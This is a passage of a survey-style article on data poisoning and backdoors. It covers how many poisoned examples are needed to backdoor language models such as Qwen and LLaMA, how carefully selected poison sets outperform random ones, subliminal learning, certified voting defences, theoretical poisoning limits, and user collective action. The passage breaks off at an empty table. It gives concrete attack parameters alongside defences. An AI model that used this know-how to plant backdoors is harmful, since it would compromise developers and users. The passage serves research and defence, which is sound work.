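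Among the same 40 models, the number of clean examples is a better predictor of the false activation rate. The rate was at most 2% for 11 of the 12 models with 1,988 or 2,386 clean examples, but for only 4 of the 28 with fewer. The total amount of clean data may therefore matter as much as the balance.

### Chance in training

A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in a training run, such as the adapter's starting weights and the order of the examples. Near the threshold, *SilentCall* trained four models for each combination of poisoned and clean counts, using the same examples but different seeds. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, the four models had attack success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%.

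The models' final training losses differed by less than 0.007, so a developer watching the loss couldn't have told which models had acquired the backdoor. The result also shows that the threshold is wide, because success was already common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Four runs are too few to estimate the probability of success for any one combination. If two of four succeed, it could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

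Lelle found a similar spread in the small model trained to flag prompt injections. With 22 poisoned examples, success averaged 69% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. That average was lower than the 79% for 21 examples. With 23 examples, the standard deviation fell to 2 points.

Lelle attributes the spread to the random choice of which examples to poison. But a single seed controlled that choice, the starting weights and the order of training, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The *SilentCall* runs show that training randomness can produce a spread this large even when the poisoned examples are fixed.

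### The same number, different examples

Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, isolated the effect of which poisoned examples are chosen. They fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-3-8B with one of three backdoors, which made it either refuse harmless requests, output a destructive command or agree to harmful requests. For each backdoor, they drew many sets of poisoned examples from a pool of 800 or 900 candidates, keeping the model, clean data, trigger and number of poisoned examples fixed.

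They also removed randomness from training by computing every update from the whole dataset at once (full-batch training), so the same set always gives the same result. To find strong sets, they trained a second model to predict a set's success from its text, and tested the sets with the highest predicted success in real fine-tuning runs.

| Backdoor | Poisoned + clean examples | Average random set | Best random set found | Selected set |
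|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 4 + 200 | 4% | 39% | 72% |
| Command | 5 + 100 | 39% | 76% | 92% |
| Compliance | 2 + 100 | 28% | 52% | 67% |
| Refusal | 9 + 900 | 20% | 58% | 80% |
| Command | 9 + 900 | 29% | 49% | 69% |
| Compliance | 5 + about 1,000 | 34% | 48% | 58% |

The "best random set" is the best of 1,500 random sets in the first three rows and the best of 120 in the others. Muhamed and colleagues give the overall range as 3% to 80%.

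A figure such as "nine examples give 20% success" is therefore an average over sets that may differ greatly. In the refusal test with four examples, 82% of random sets never triggered a refusal. The average is the success rate to expect from an attacker who picks examples at random. Assessing the worst case requires the strongest set, but there are about 10²¹ ways to choose nine examples from 900, so nobody can be sure of having found it.

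Whether a given number of examples is enough also depends on which examples are chosen. Five examples are enough for 90% success on the command backdoor with the selected set, but not with any of the 1,500 random sets, judging by the best one that Muhamed and colleagues identified.

The spread is probably close to its widest in these tests, because Muhamed and colleagues used the smallest number of examples that had any real effect. The choice of examples should matter less when more are used, as it did for images in *BackdoorBench*. The advantage of a selected set also depends on knowing the victim's model. On nine other models, the best of ten selected sets beat the best of ten random ones in only 16 of 27 comparisons. The search costs roughly $75 to $150 in computing for one of the smaller tests.

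Poisoned examples also don't contribute independently. When the researchers built a set for the refusal backdoor one example at a time, always adding the one that helped most, the success rate was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. The gain from each added example can therefore grow before it shrinks. Four copies of the strongest single example gave 0%, so repeating an example did not have the same effect as adding different ones.

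### Thresholds quoted as percentages

Lelle also gives the thresholds of 15, 19 and 23 poisoned examples as percentages of the 546 clean examples (2.7%, 3.5% and 4.2%). Most papers divide by all training examples instead, which would make the thresholds 2.7%, 3.4% and 4.0%.

Lelle varied the model, the adapter's rank and the trigger, but not the size of the clean dataset. The number and the fraction of poisoned examples therefore always rose together, so the percentages don't show that the fraction matters rather than the number.

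Separating the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their fraction would require deciding how long to train. Lelle trained for 200 steps of 16 examples each, or about six passes through the data. With ten times as much clean data and the same 200 steps, the model would train on only about 13 of the 23 poisoned examples, once each. The attack would probably fail, and this could be mistaken for evidence that the fraction matters when the model had simply trained on less poisoned data. The *SilentCall* runs avoid this problem because they fix the number of passes.

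### Clean data that brings out a backdoor

Clean data can also create a backdoor. A model fine-tuned on the output of another copy can pick up that copy's habits even from unrelated data, an effect called subliminal learning. In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to use only German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words.

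Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists, written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Longer training doesn't explain the change, because the model still never answered in German after the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, it answered in German at most 4% of the time.

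With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, German answers peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell to zero when all or none were. The number of poisoned lists still mattered, since with 100,000 clean lists the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the behaviour.

The explanation that Clarke and colleagues propose is that poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. Every one contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name), so the model can link German to either. Training favours the task because it is the more prominent feature. Clean examples of the same task rule that out and leave only the name. A simple regression model of this process gives the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out:

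share = 1 / ( 1 + c/p + c/(a + qn) )

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, which Clarke and colleagues use as an illustration, and q = 1, the formula gives:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Share of the behaviour |
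|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 25% |
| 50,000 | 0 | 3% |

The benefit of adding clean data diminishes quickly, and the number of poisoned examples limits how much it can help. The claim in the last row doesn't always hold in practice. A smaller model, Gemma-3-4b, learned the behaviour from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone.

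The clean data must resemble the poisoned data. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. They found the same pattern in an MNIST classifier that they trained to read the digits 0 to 4 as 7 when the image contained a patch. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised the patch's success rate on digits they had never poisoned from 10% to 61%, while adding 9,000 clean images of other digits lowered it to 6%. On the digits 0 to 4, the patch almost always worked even without the extra clean images.

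This helps reconcile the result with *SilentCall*, where too little clean data made the backdoor fire too often. *SilentCall* tested models on the same kind of task as in the training data, so a model that linked the extra command to the task issued it on nearly every request. Clarke and colleagues tested ordinary conversation, which did not involve continuing a list, so a behaviour linked to that task never appeared. In both cases, clean data may have led the model to link the behaviour to the trigger instead of the task.

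### When clean data still dilutes the poison

In another experiment, Muhamed and colleagues doubled the number of clean examples while keeping the selected poisoned sets fixed. The attack's success rate fell to 0% for all three backdoors under full-batch training. With ordinary training in batches of 32, the attack still partly worked, and its success rate reached 71% for some seeds.

The roughly constant number of poisoned examples needed may depend on training in small batches, which is how developers normally train language models. In a batch of 32, each poisoned example accounts for 1/32 of the update however large the dataset is, and more clean data only adds updates between those that include poisoned examples. In full-batch training with four poisoned and 200 clean examples, each poisoned example accounts for 1/204 of every update, and doubling the clean data cuts this to 1/404.

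Even then, Clarke and colleagues found that further clean data weakened the backdoor once batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. For their batches of 128, that means a poison fraction below about 0.8%. This limit doesn't apply everywhere, since Souly and colleagues found that clean data weakened the backdoor little at much lower fractions in pretraining.

### Larger models

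*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), is an early study of how model size affects poisoning. Muhamed and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger models need fewer poisoned examples. They also cite Souly and colleagues for this, although Souly and colleagues mainly found that the number needed stays roughly constant across model sizes.

The clearest later support comes from Lelle, who compared two models from the same family. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed about 23 poisoned examples for reliable success, while the 7-billion-parameter model needed at most 15.

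Other comparisons between larger and smaller models are harder to interpret. Muhamed and colleagues backdoored Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, with two poisoned examples among 200 clean ones. Random pairs succeeded 16% of the time on average, and a selected pair 72%. But two poisoned examples also gave a 68% success rate on a model with 360 million parameters, when there were only 20 clean examples. In the German experiment, Qwen3-8B needed fewer poisoned lists than the smaller Gemma model when clean lists were present, but only Gemma learned reliably without clean lists. The two models also differed in family and training settings.

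### Why the numbers range from tens to a thousand

The table compares one result from each of the four studies. The count for the refusal backdoor gave 20% success on average and 80% with the selected set. The count for the German backdoor is the number at which the behaviour began to appear.

| Model and backdoor | Poisoned examples | Passes through the data | Examples × passes | Learning rate |
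|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, fixed refusal | 9 | 100 | 900 | 0.0001 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, one-word label | 23 | about 6 | about 130 | 0.0002 |
| Qwen3-8B, answers in German | about 500 | 10 | about 5,000 | 0.0008 |
| Qwen3-4B, extra command | about 1,000 | 2 | about 2,000 | 0.0002 |

Repetition accounts for part of the range. The command backdoor needed about 110 times as many poisoned examples as the refusal backdoor, but only about twice as many exposures to them, counting repeats. Across all four rows, the number of exposures still varies about fortyfold. None of the four studies varied only the number of training passes while using a normal mixture of poisoned and clean data.

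The number of poisoned examples needed probably also depends on the behaviour. A one-word label or a fixed sentence is easier to learn than a working command alongside a legitimate one, and German is hard to learn from lists of numbers. The only controlled comparison is between the refusal and command backdoors of Muhamed and colleagues. With nine poisoned and 900 clean examples, random sets averaged 20% for refusal and 29% for the command. Both backdoors required the model to produce a fixed string, so the comparison is weak evidence about complex behaviours.

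The evidence on the learning rate and the adapter is better. In controlled tests by Souly and colleagues, a lower learning rate increased the number of poisoned examples needed several-fold. Lelle varied the adapter's rank while keeping the number of poisoned examples at 25. The backdoor's success rate averaged 53% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while clean accuracy barely changed. A smaller adapter may therefore make a backdoor harder to learn with little loss of accuracy on the ordinary task, as the narrow bottlenecks used by Zhu and colleagues did for some triggers.

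The threshold can depend on how success is defined. Of the four *SilentCall* runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, two met the 90% standard for success, and three would have met an 80% standard.

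## The defender's numbers: how much poison can be tolerated or found

The counts so far come mostly from successful attacks. When an attack with fewer poisoned examples fails, a better one might still succeed. To know that a given amount of poison is harmless, a developer needs a training method that limits what any attacker can do. The amount such a method tolerates can grow with the dataset, even though a near-constant number of documents is enough to backdoor a language model trained normally.

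### Voting over separate parts of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the influence of each training example by splitting the training set into parts that don't overlap, training a separate model on each part and having the models vote on every new input. An example's own content determines which part it goes to. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by the number of parts. An attacker who adds an image therefore changes only one part. Levine and Feizi also fix the order of the examples and the random seeds, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model.

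Suppose a developer splits the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into 250 parts of about 200 images. Given a picture of a truck with a trigger on it, 140 models vote for "truck", 80 for the attacker's target, "cat", and 30 for other classes. Each added image can at most turn one truck vote into a cat vote, which cuts the lead of 60 by two. After 29 added images, "truck" still wins by 111 to 109. The 30th can produce a tie, which a fixed ranking of the classes decides. In general,

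guaranteed number = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

This holds whatever the added images look like, even if the attacker knows which part each will join. The guarantee can't exceed half the number of parts, because the largest possible lead is a unanimous vote. An altered image counts as two changes, since removing the original can affect one part and adding the new version another. The guarantee therefore covers only half as many images if the attacker puts triggers on existing ones.

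The developer doesn't need a clean copy of the data. If the vote on the received data is guaranteed to withstand up to 29 changes, and the attacker made at most 29, the clean data would have given the same answer. For backdoors, the trigger must also not fool models trained on clean data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains.

### Certified numbers and their cost

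The last column of the table shows how many images an attacker could add or remove while Levine and Feizi could still guarantee a correct answer for half of the test images.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
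| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On MNIST, the method tolerates changes equal to 0.75% of the training set and still classifies 96% of digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, it tolerates nine changes, or 0.02% of the training set, and classifies 70% of images correctly. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached 89%, so the guarantee lowers accuracy by roughly 19 percentage points, although the two network designs differ.

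Using more parts gives more votes, but each model learns from fewer images. With 250 parts on CIFAR-10, guaranteeing a prediction against five changes requires a lead of about 10 votes, and the models were so weak that many images had no larger lead. With 1,000 parts, the vote was wrong on more than half the images, so correct predictions could not be guaranteed for half of them against any number of changes.

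The shortage of images seems to matter more than the shortage of labels. If the attacker can change labels but not images, every model can safely learn visual features from the whole unlabelled collection. In that setting, Levine and Feizi guaranteed robustness to 392 changed labels for half the CIFAR-10 test images, with 89.0% clean accuracy.

Nine images is far fewer than the 75 that Tsipras and colleagues used to plant a very effective backdoor, but they attacked a single ordinary network, and the number needed to defeat the vote is unknown. The proof assumes that one poisoned image always changes a model's vote, which is probably too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a calculation of how many changed labels each model can withstand. With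 this calculation, an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 split into 10 parts tolerated up to 26.5% more changed labels than one using 1,000 parts did under the old assumption. The paper's main results apply to infinitely wide networks and cover only changed labels, so they give no guarantee against added triggers.

### Later improvements

Later methods keep the vote but can certify tolerance of more poison. Finite Aggregation, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), gives each example to several models in a fixed pattern, so the parts overlap. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round between the two leading classes, in which every model votes for whichever it scores higher. Models that first voted for another class now help decide between these two, which usually widens the lead. In the strongest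 version, several models trained on the same part with different seeds share one vote.

The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test pictures with a guaranteed correct answer, using 50 parts.

| Method | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite Aggregation, 16 times the models | 60.6% | 48.9% | 34.6% | 19.9% |
| Run-off, 16 models per part | 61.9% | 52.7% | 41.5% | 27.5% |
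| Run-off, 32 models per part | 66.0% | 61.5% | 56.1% | 47.6% |

In the last row, the method tolerates about 19 changes for half the pictures, twice the original nine. That row needs caution because going from 16 to 32 models per part adds 20 percentage points at 20 changes, whereas in every other test where Rezaei and colleagues doubled the models per part, the result changed by less than half a point. They don't explain the exception, and their largest reported gain over Finite Aggregation, almost 28 points, depends on it. On MNIST, the best version with 1,200 parts guaranteed 70% of digits against 400 changes and 45% against 500, so the number of changes tolerated for half the digits is still in the 400s.

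Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, take a different approach that also covers the trigger. They train on random subsets of the data with random noise added, add noise to the test input too, and average the predictions. Their guarantee combines limits on how many examples the attacker alters, how far each one moves and how far the trigger moves the test input. It suits faint triggers but can't cover one that changes the input more than the limit allows.

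Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extend voting to language models, which vote on each word or part of a word. They also distinguish keeping an answer unchanged from ruling out a particular harmful answer. Suppose 60 of 100 models vote for one word, 25 for a second, 15 for others and none for a harmful word. Eighteen poisoned examples could put the second word in front, but the harmful word would need about 31. For models that call software tools, Ghitu and Wicker ruled out specified wrong calls with up to 0.5% of the fine-tuning data modified. In tests with actual backdoor attacks, voting cut the attacks' success rate from between 40% and 48% to below 6%. Voting is slow, however, because many models have to run for each answer.

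### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose a limit on how much poison even a perfect defence could tolerate, based on how hard the task is to learn. For a given test input, let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can predict its label reliably. They conjecture that, with a training set of N examples, no learner can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned ones. Under the conjecture, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data could make any learner do no better than guessing by changing about that many examples on average.

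For example, suppose one email in 1,000 contains a certain rare word, and only the labels of those emails show whether the word indicates spam. A learner needs on the order of n = 1,000 emails to see the word once. A training set of N = 100,000 has about 100 emails with the word. If the attacker relabels 50 of them, half are labeled spam and half are not, and no learner can tell which labels are correct. Since N/n is 100, the attacker's 50 changes match N/n up to a constant factor.

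The general argument compares two possible worlds in which the test input has different correct labels. Let δ be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. In the email example, δ is 1/1,000. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell the worlds apart. An attacker can make N examples from one world look exactly like N from the other by changing δN of them on average. If about 1/δ examples are also enough for the best learner, then the number it needs, n, is about 1/δ, and the attacker needs to change about N/n examples.

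Wang, Levine and Feizi apply this to three kinds of task:

- In instance memorisation, there are m unrelated inputs, and the label of one reveals nothing about the others. Learning a given label takes on the order of m examples, and poisoning a fraction of about 1/m defeats any learner.
- In bijection uncovering, the learner can already sort inputs into k groups and lacks only their names. The same rule holds with k in place of m.
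- In Gaussian classification, each of k classes is a round cloud of points. Learning takes at least the order of k/Δ examples, and a poison fraction of about Δ/k is enough, where Δ is small if the input is almost equally far from the two nearest class centres.

The first two cases fit exactly, because seeing one correct label is enough. The third is weaker because k/Δ is only a minimum, and with noisy data a learner can need many more clean examples than that. For example, if a coin lands heads 51% of the time, a learner needs about 2,500 tosses to pick the likelier side with 84% probability. For a million tosses, N/n is therefore 400, but an attacker would have to turn about 10,000 heads into tails to erase the majority. The ratio between these two numbers grows as the coin gets fairer, so no constant factor bounds it. For noisy tasks, the conjecture can therefore understate how much poison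 a good learner tolerates.

The conjecture also lets the attacker choose new poison for each test input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that this may exaggerate the power of attacks that must damage many predictions at once. The objection probably matters less for backdoors, where the same poisoned examples can work on every input that contains the trigger.

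Voting comes close to the conjectured limit. If each part holds n examples, there are N/n models, most of them right, and the winner's lead is a fixed share of N/n. Using models that learn from less data could therefore let the vote tolerate more changes. Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this by training each model on a wider variety of altered copies of its images. On CIFAR-10, the models reached the same accuracy with half the data, and the vote tolerated about twice as many changes. On traffic signs, they needed a quarter to a third of the data, and the vote tolerated more than three times as many. These experiments confirm that voting benefits from data-efficient models, but they don't test whether some other defence could exceed N/n.

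### A proved limit for the worst case

Hanneke and colleagues give a related limit that needs no conjecture, an error bound on the order of the VC dimension times the poison fraction. Their voting learner achieves it with about seven times as many parts as poisoned examples. They also show that, for almost any class of rules, there is some distribution of data on which no learner does better by more than a constant factor. The conjecture goes further because it covers each particular task and test input, not just the worst distribution.

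The two results have the same scale. Up to constant factors, the linear classifier with 100 features needs about 2,000 clean examples to reach 5% error. The error bound stays at 5% up to a poison fraction of 0.05/101, or about one example in 2,000, which is again N/n.

This assumes that some rule in the class labels everything correctly. Hanneke and colleagues show that if none does, an attacker can force a learner without randomness to make about twice as many errors as the best rule. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* proves that a learner that makes random choices can avoid this, even if the attacker sees those choices in advance. Such a learner can keep its excess error over the best rule to about the square root of the product of the VC dimension and the poison fraction. To limit the excess error to 5%, the 100-feature classifier could tolerate only about 25 poisoned examples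 in a million, compared with about 500 when a perfect rule exists, ignoring constants in both cases.

### Why a constant count can still defeat ordinary training

The conjectured tolerance of N/n poisoned examples describes the best possible learner, which should tolerate 1,000 times as many when the dataset is 1,000 times larger. The conjecture doesn't imply that ordinary training gets near this limit, so it doesn't contradict the near-constant counts in earlier sections.

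For the 100-feature classifier, ignoring constants, the best learner tolerates about 500 poisoned examples in a million and 500,000 in a billion. By Manoj and Blum's theorem, 2,080 poisoned examples are enough at either size to backdoor a learner that fits every training example, if the trigger uses a direction that ordinary data leave empty. More clean data help only the best learner, which works by voting, because they add voters unaffected by the poison.

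Closing that gap for a large language model would be very expensive. A vote that is certain to survive 250 added documents, the number Souly and colleagues used, needs at least 500 models, even if they all agree. Splitting their largest corpus, 260 billion tokens, among 500 models would give each one 520 million. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for the whole corpus. Voting is more practical for fine-tuning, since all the models can start from the same pretrained one. But it then protects only against poison in the fine-tuning data, because every model would inherit any backdoor from pretraining.

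### Learning the trigger rule

A developer could try to work out which inputs activate a backdoor instead of preventing it. Blocking known triggers may not be enough, because a rule such as "any text in a certain style" allows endless new triggers. An attacker might hope to use a rule that works like a digital signature, so that only the holder of a secret key can produce or recognise triggers.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that poisoning can't install a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn from examples, if the rule affects training only through the labels. The attacker's training procedure takes examples labelled "trigger" or "not trigger" and produces a model that tells the two apart on new inputs. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can therefore learn the rule by running the same procedure, with the same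 expected error rates.

The proof doesn't cover attackers who edit the model's parameters directly, as in Christiano and colleagues' setting, or who tailor poisoned inputs to a secret key. It also excludes most clean-label attacks, where the information is in the inputs rather than the labels.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the model had to multiply all 16 numbers by secret weights, add the results and check the remainder after dividing by 1,024. Each attack used 10,000 triggers. The accuracies below average the accuracy on triggers and the accuracy on other inputs, so guessing gives 50%.

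| Rule | Attacker's model, training examples | Attacker's model, new inputs | Defender's model, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised most of their training examples but learned nothing that worked on new ones. Secrecy alone did not keep the defender from learning the easy rule, which also depended on a secret. The attacker and defender also learned about equally well on three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. With 10,000 triggers each, the attacker's average accuracy was between 79% and 90%, and the defender's was within two percentage points of it.

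### More complex triggers need more examples

In another experiment, Kaneko's triggers required 1 to 10 particular strings to appear in the same text. The harmless examples included texts with some of the strings but not all. Kaneko trained attackers' and defenders' models on 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 examples, with five seeds each, and recorded the smallest number of examples that brought the average error on new inputs down to 5%.

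Both the attacker and the defender needed more examples when the trigger had more strings. The defender needed either the same number as the attacker or one step more. Since each step is about a threefold increase, the true requirements could still differ by a factor of almost ten. The proof assumes that the defender repeats the attacker's training exactly, but the defender's models answered yes or no instead of producing the attacker's fixed response.

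The 5% standard is stricter than a high attack success rate. A model that responds to any nine of the ten strings would activate on every full trigger, but also on many of the harmless examples. To meet the standard, a model has to learn that each string is necessary, which probably explains much of the extra data. An attacker who accepts some false activations might need fewer examples. The counts also appear to include the harmless examples, so they aren't directly comparable with the poison counts in other studies.

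### Where the defender's labels come from

The defender's weak point is the supply of labelled triggers. In the main comparison, Kaneko labelled the defender's examples with the attacker's own rule, which a real defender wouldn't have. Kaneko suggests that real examples could come from deliberate testing or from investigations after an attack, and harmless inputs from ordinary usage logs. Before any attack, a developer may have no triggers, and an attacker can make them harder to collect by choosing ones that rarely occur.

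Kaneko therefore also tried an existing search method, Piccolo, which searches the backdoored model's internals for strings that make the attacker's response more likely. The defender put these strings into new texts, mixed those texts with ordinary ones, and labelled each text by whether the model gave the attacker's response. For triggers of one or two strings, this worked as well as labels from the true rule. For three to eight strings, it took about one step more data. With nine strings, some runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and with ten strings, most failed.

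Even this test favored the defender. The search required full access to the model, and the defender knew the exact response to look for, a fixed sentence. The attacker had also trained the backdoor on 10,000 examples, which probably made it easier to find than one trained on the smallest number that works.

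## People who alter their own data: collective action and protective poisoning

Some people who alter training data are entitled to do so because the data are their own. Freelancers on a job platform, for example, write the profiles that the platform uses to train its classifiers. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) asked how many users must coordinate their changes to steer such a system. Artists similarly alter their pictures to disrupt image generators that train on them without permission.

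### A shared signal has the form of a backdoor

Suppose the members of a group all add the same unusual mark to their résumés and list the same skill, "web developer". Hardt and colleagues call the mark a signal. If the platform's classifier learns to associate the mark with the skill, it will assign that skill to any résumé with the mark, whatever else the résumé contains. The mark is the trigger, the skill is the target label, and the members' résumés are the poisoned examples. Members who can't change their labels can add the mark only to résumés that already list the skill, as in a clean-label attack.

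The group's success is the share of test inputs that get the target label once they carry the signal:

success = P( f(g(x)) = y* )

Here g adds the signal to an input x, f is the trained classifier and y* is the target label. Unlike the usual attack success rate, this measure includes inputs that already belong to the target class.

### The lower bound on success

For members who change both their text and their labels, Hardt and colleagues prove that

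success ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × (((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)) × ξ

- α is the group's share of the training data.
- ξ is the share of ordinary inputs that already carry the signal.
- Δ measures the contrary evidence. For an ordinary input with the signal, it is the gap between the probability of the likeliest label and that of the target label, taken at its largest. It lies between 0 and 1.
- ε is the learner's distance from optimal. For each input with the signal, the learner picks the likeliest label according to probabilities that may be off by up to ε. An optimal learner has an ε of 0, and the bound becomes useless as ε approaches 0.5.

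An optimal learner gets a given marked résumé wrong only if the group's examples of it, weighted by α, are no more common than the outsiders' examples, weighted by (1 − α)Δ. Adding up this inequality over all the marked résumés that the learner gets wrong shows that α times the failure rate is at most (1 − α)Δξ. Dividing by α bounds the failure rate by (1 − α)Δξ/α.

Suppose a platform has a million freelancers, 5,000 of them join the group (α = 0.5%), and 0.01% of ordinary résumés already contain the mark. In the worst case, none of those ordinary résumés with the mark has the target label, so Δ is 1. An optimal learner then fails on at most 199 × 0.0001, or 2%, of marked résumés, so success is at least 98%. The guaranteed success rate is 97.5% with ε = 0.1 and 90% with ε = 0.4.

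### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform, each tagged with up to ten IT skills. They fine-tuned a small pretrained language model on 25,000 résumés and tested it on the rest. The signal was a rarely used dash repeated throughout the text. In more than 2,000 training runs, they varied the size of the group, the target skill and the training settings. They counted how often the model included the target skill among its predictions for a marked résumé, and how often it ranked that skill first.

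When the group changed both text and labels, success was nearly perfect with fewer than 100 altered résumés, or 0.4% of the training set. Altering more, up to 250, could therefore improve success very little.

Changing only the text took far more résumés. The model began to include the target skill reliably when about 10% of the résumés with that skill carried the mark, which gives these approximate numbers:

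| Target skill | Training résumés with the skill | Altered résumés needed | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database administrator | 11% | 275 | 1% |
| Web developer | 23% | 575 | 2% |
| Software developer | 50% | 1,250 | 5% |

The number needed varied more than fourfold but stayed at about the same share of the class. One possible reason is that the model can learn a common skill's ordinary vocabulary from more unmarked examples, so it relies less on the mark. The last row also needs a baseline, because a model should predict "software developer" for about half of all résumés even without a signal.

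Changing only the text didn't reliably make the target skill the model's first choice. The bound for this strategy includes p, the smallest probability of the target label for any ordinary input. For an optimal learner,

success > 1 − (1 − p)ξ/(pα)

If p is 0.1, the guaranteed success rate in the example above falls from 98% to 82%. Hardt and colleagues tested this explanation by assigning random labels to some of the training résumés, so that every label was at least somewhat likely for every résumé, and success rose sharply. Shorter training lowered success for both strategies, while the spacing of the dashes made little difference.

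The training set always contained 25,000 résumés, so the experiment can't show whether the group's share or its number of members mattered.

### When to plan by share and when by number

Hardt and colleagues state their bound in shares, whereas the number of poisoned examples decided the outcome in most of the language-model experiments. The two fit together once the bound is rewritten in numbers. The term ((1 − α)/α) × ξ is simply

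outsiders whose data carry the signal / members of the group

In the example, about 100 outsiders have the mark and the group has 5,000 members, which gives the same 2%. The size of the platform matters only because it affects how many outsiders have the mark.

If the signal is absent from everyone else's data, no example contradicts the group and the ratio is zero. The bound then guarantees complete success for a group of any size, even a single person. This guarantee is unrealistic because the theorem assumes a learner that already knows the exact distribution of the data, including its rarest inputs. A real model has to learn the signal from a limited number of examples and updates. The bound therefore can't be used to calculate how many members a group with a unique signal needs. That number can only be found by experiment, and in the résumé test it was under 100.

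If a group's signal already occurs naturally, the group should plan around the share of the data it alters, since a platform with ten times as many users will have ten times as many contrary examples. If the signal is new, the group should plan around the number of examples it alters, starting from an experiment with a similar model and task. The share would matter again if the platform trained models on separate parts of its data and combined their votes, because this method can tolerate more altered data as the dataset grows.

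*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) defines the learner's permitted error, ε, over the whole dataset instead of separately for each input, so a learner could make all of its permitted errors on the signal. The paper's bound therefore gives no guarantee unless the group's share of the data exceeds ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1%, a group needs slightly more than 0.1% of the data for a guarantee, whatever the dataset's size. Real networks often seem to fit the trigger early instead, as Li and colleagues found for images, which favours the group.

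A group sees only its members' data, so it may also be unsure whether its signal is absent elsewhere. Gauthier and colleagues derived a guarantee that a group can calculate from those data alone. In the simplest case (an optimal learner, two labels, one form of the signal and 95% confidence), their formula requires about 24,000 members among a million users (2.4%) and 2.2 million among a billion (0.2%). The required number therefore grows with the number of users, but more slowly.

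These figures are high partly because the formula uses an inequality that Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge is loose for rare events. A rougher calculation gives much lower figures. If none of n members had the signal beforehand, the group can be about 95% confident that at most 3/n of all users have it. The members outnumber the possible contrary examples once n² exceeds three times the number of users, which takes about 1,700 members among a million users and 55,000 among a billion. A group that invents a long random mark can rule out natural occurrences without this estimate.

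Gauthier and colleagues also explain why success can rise in steps. A signal may take several forms, such as the same mark combined with different job titles, and the amount of contrary evidence differs for each form. As the group grows, it succeeds first with the forms that have the least evidence against them. With many forms, the steps merge into the S-shaped curve seen in other poisoning experiments.

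### What more members add

The bound shows how quickly returns diminish for a signal that occurs naturally. The table assumes an optimal learner and the same platform of a million freelancers.

| Members | Share of users | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|
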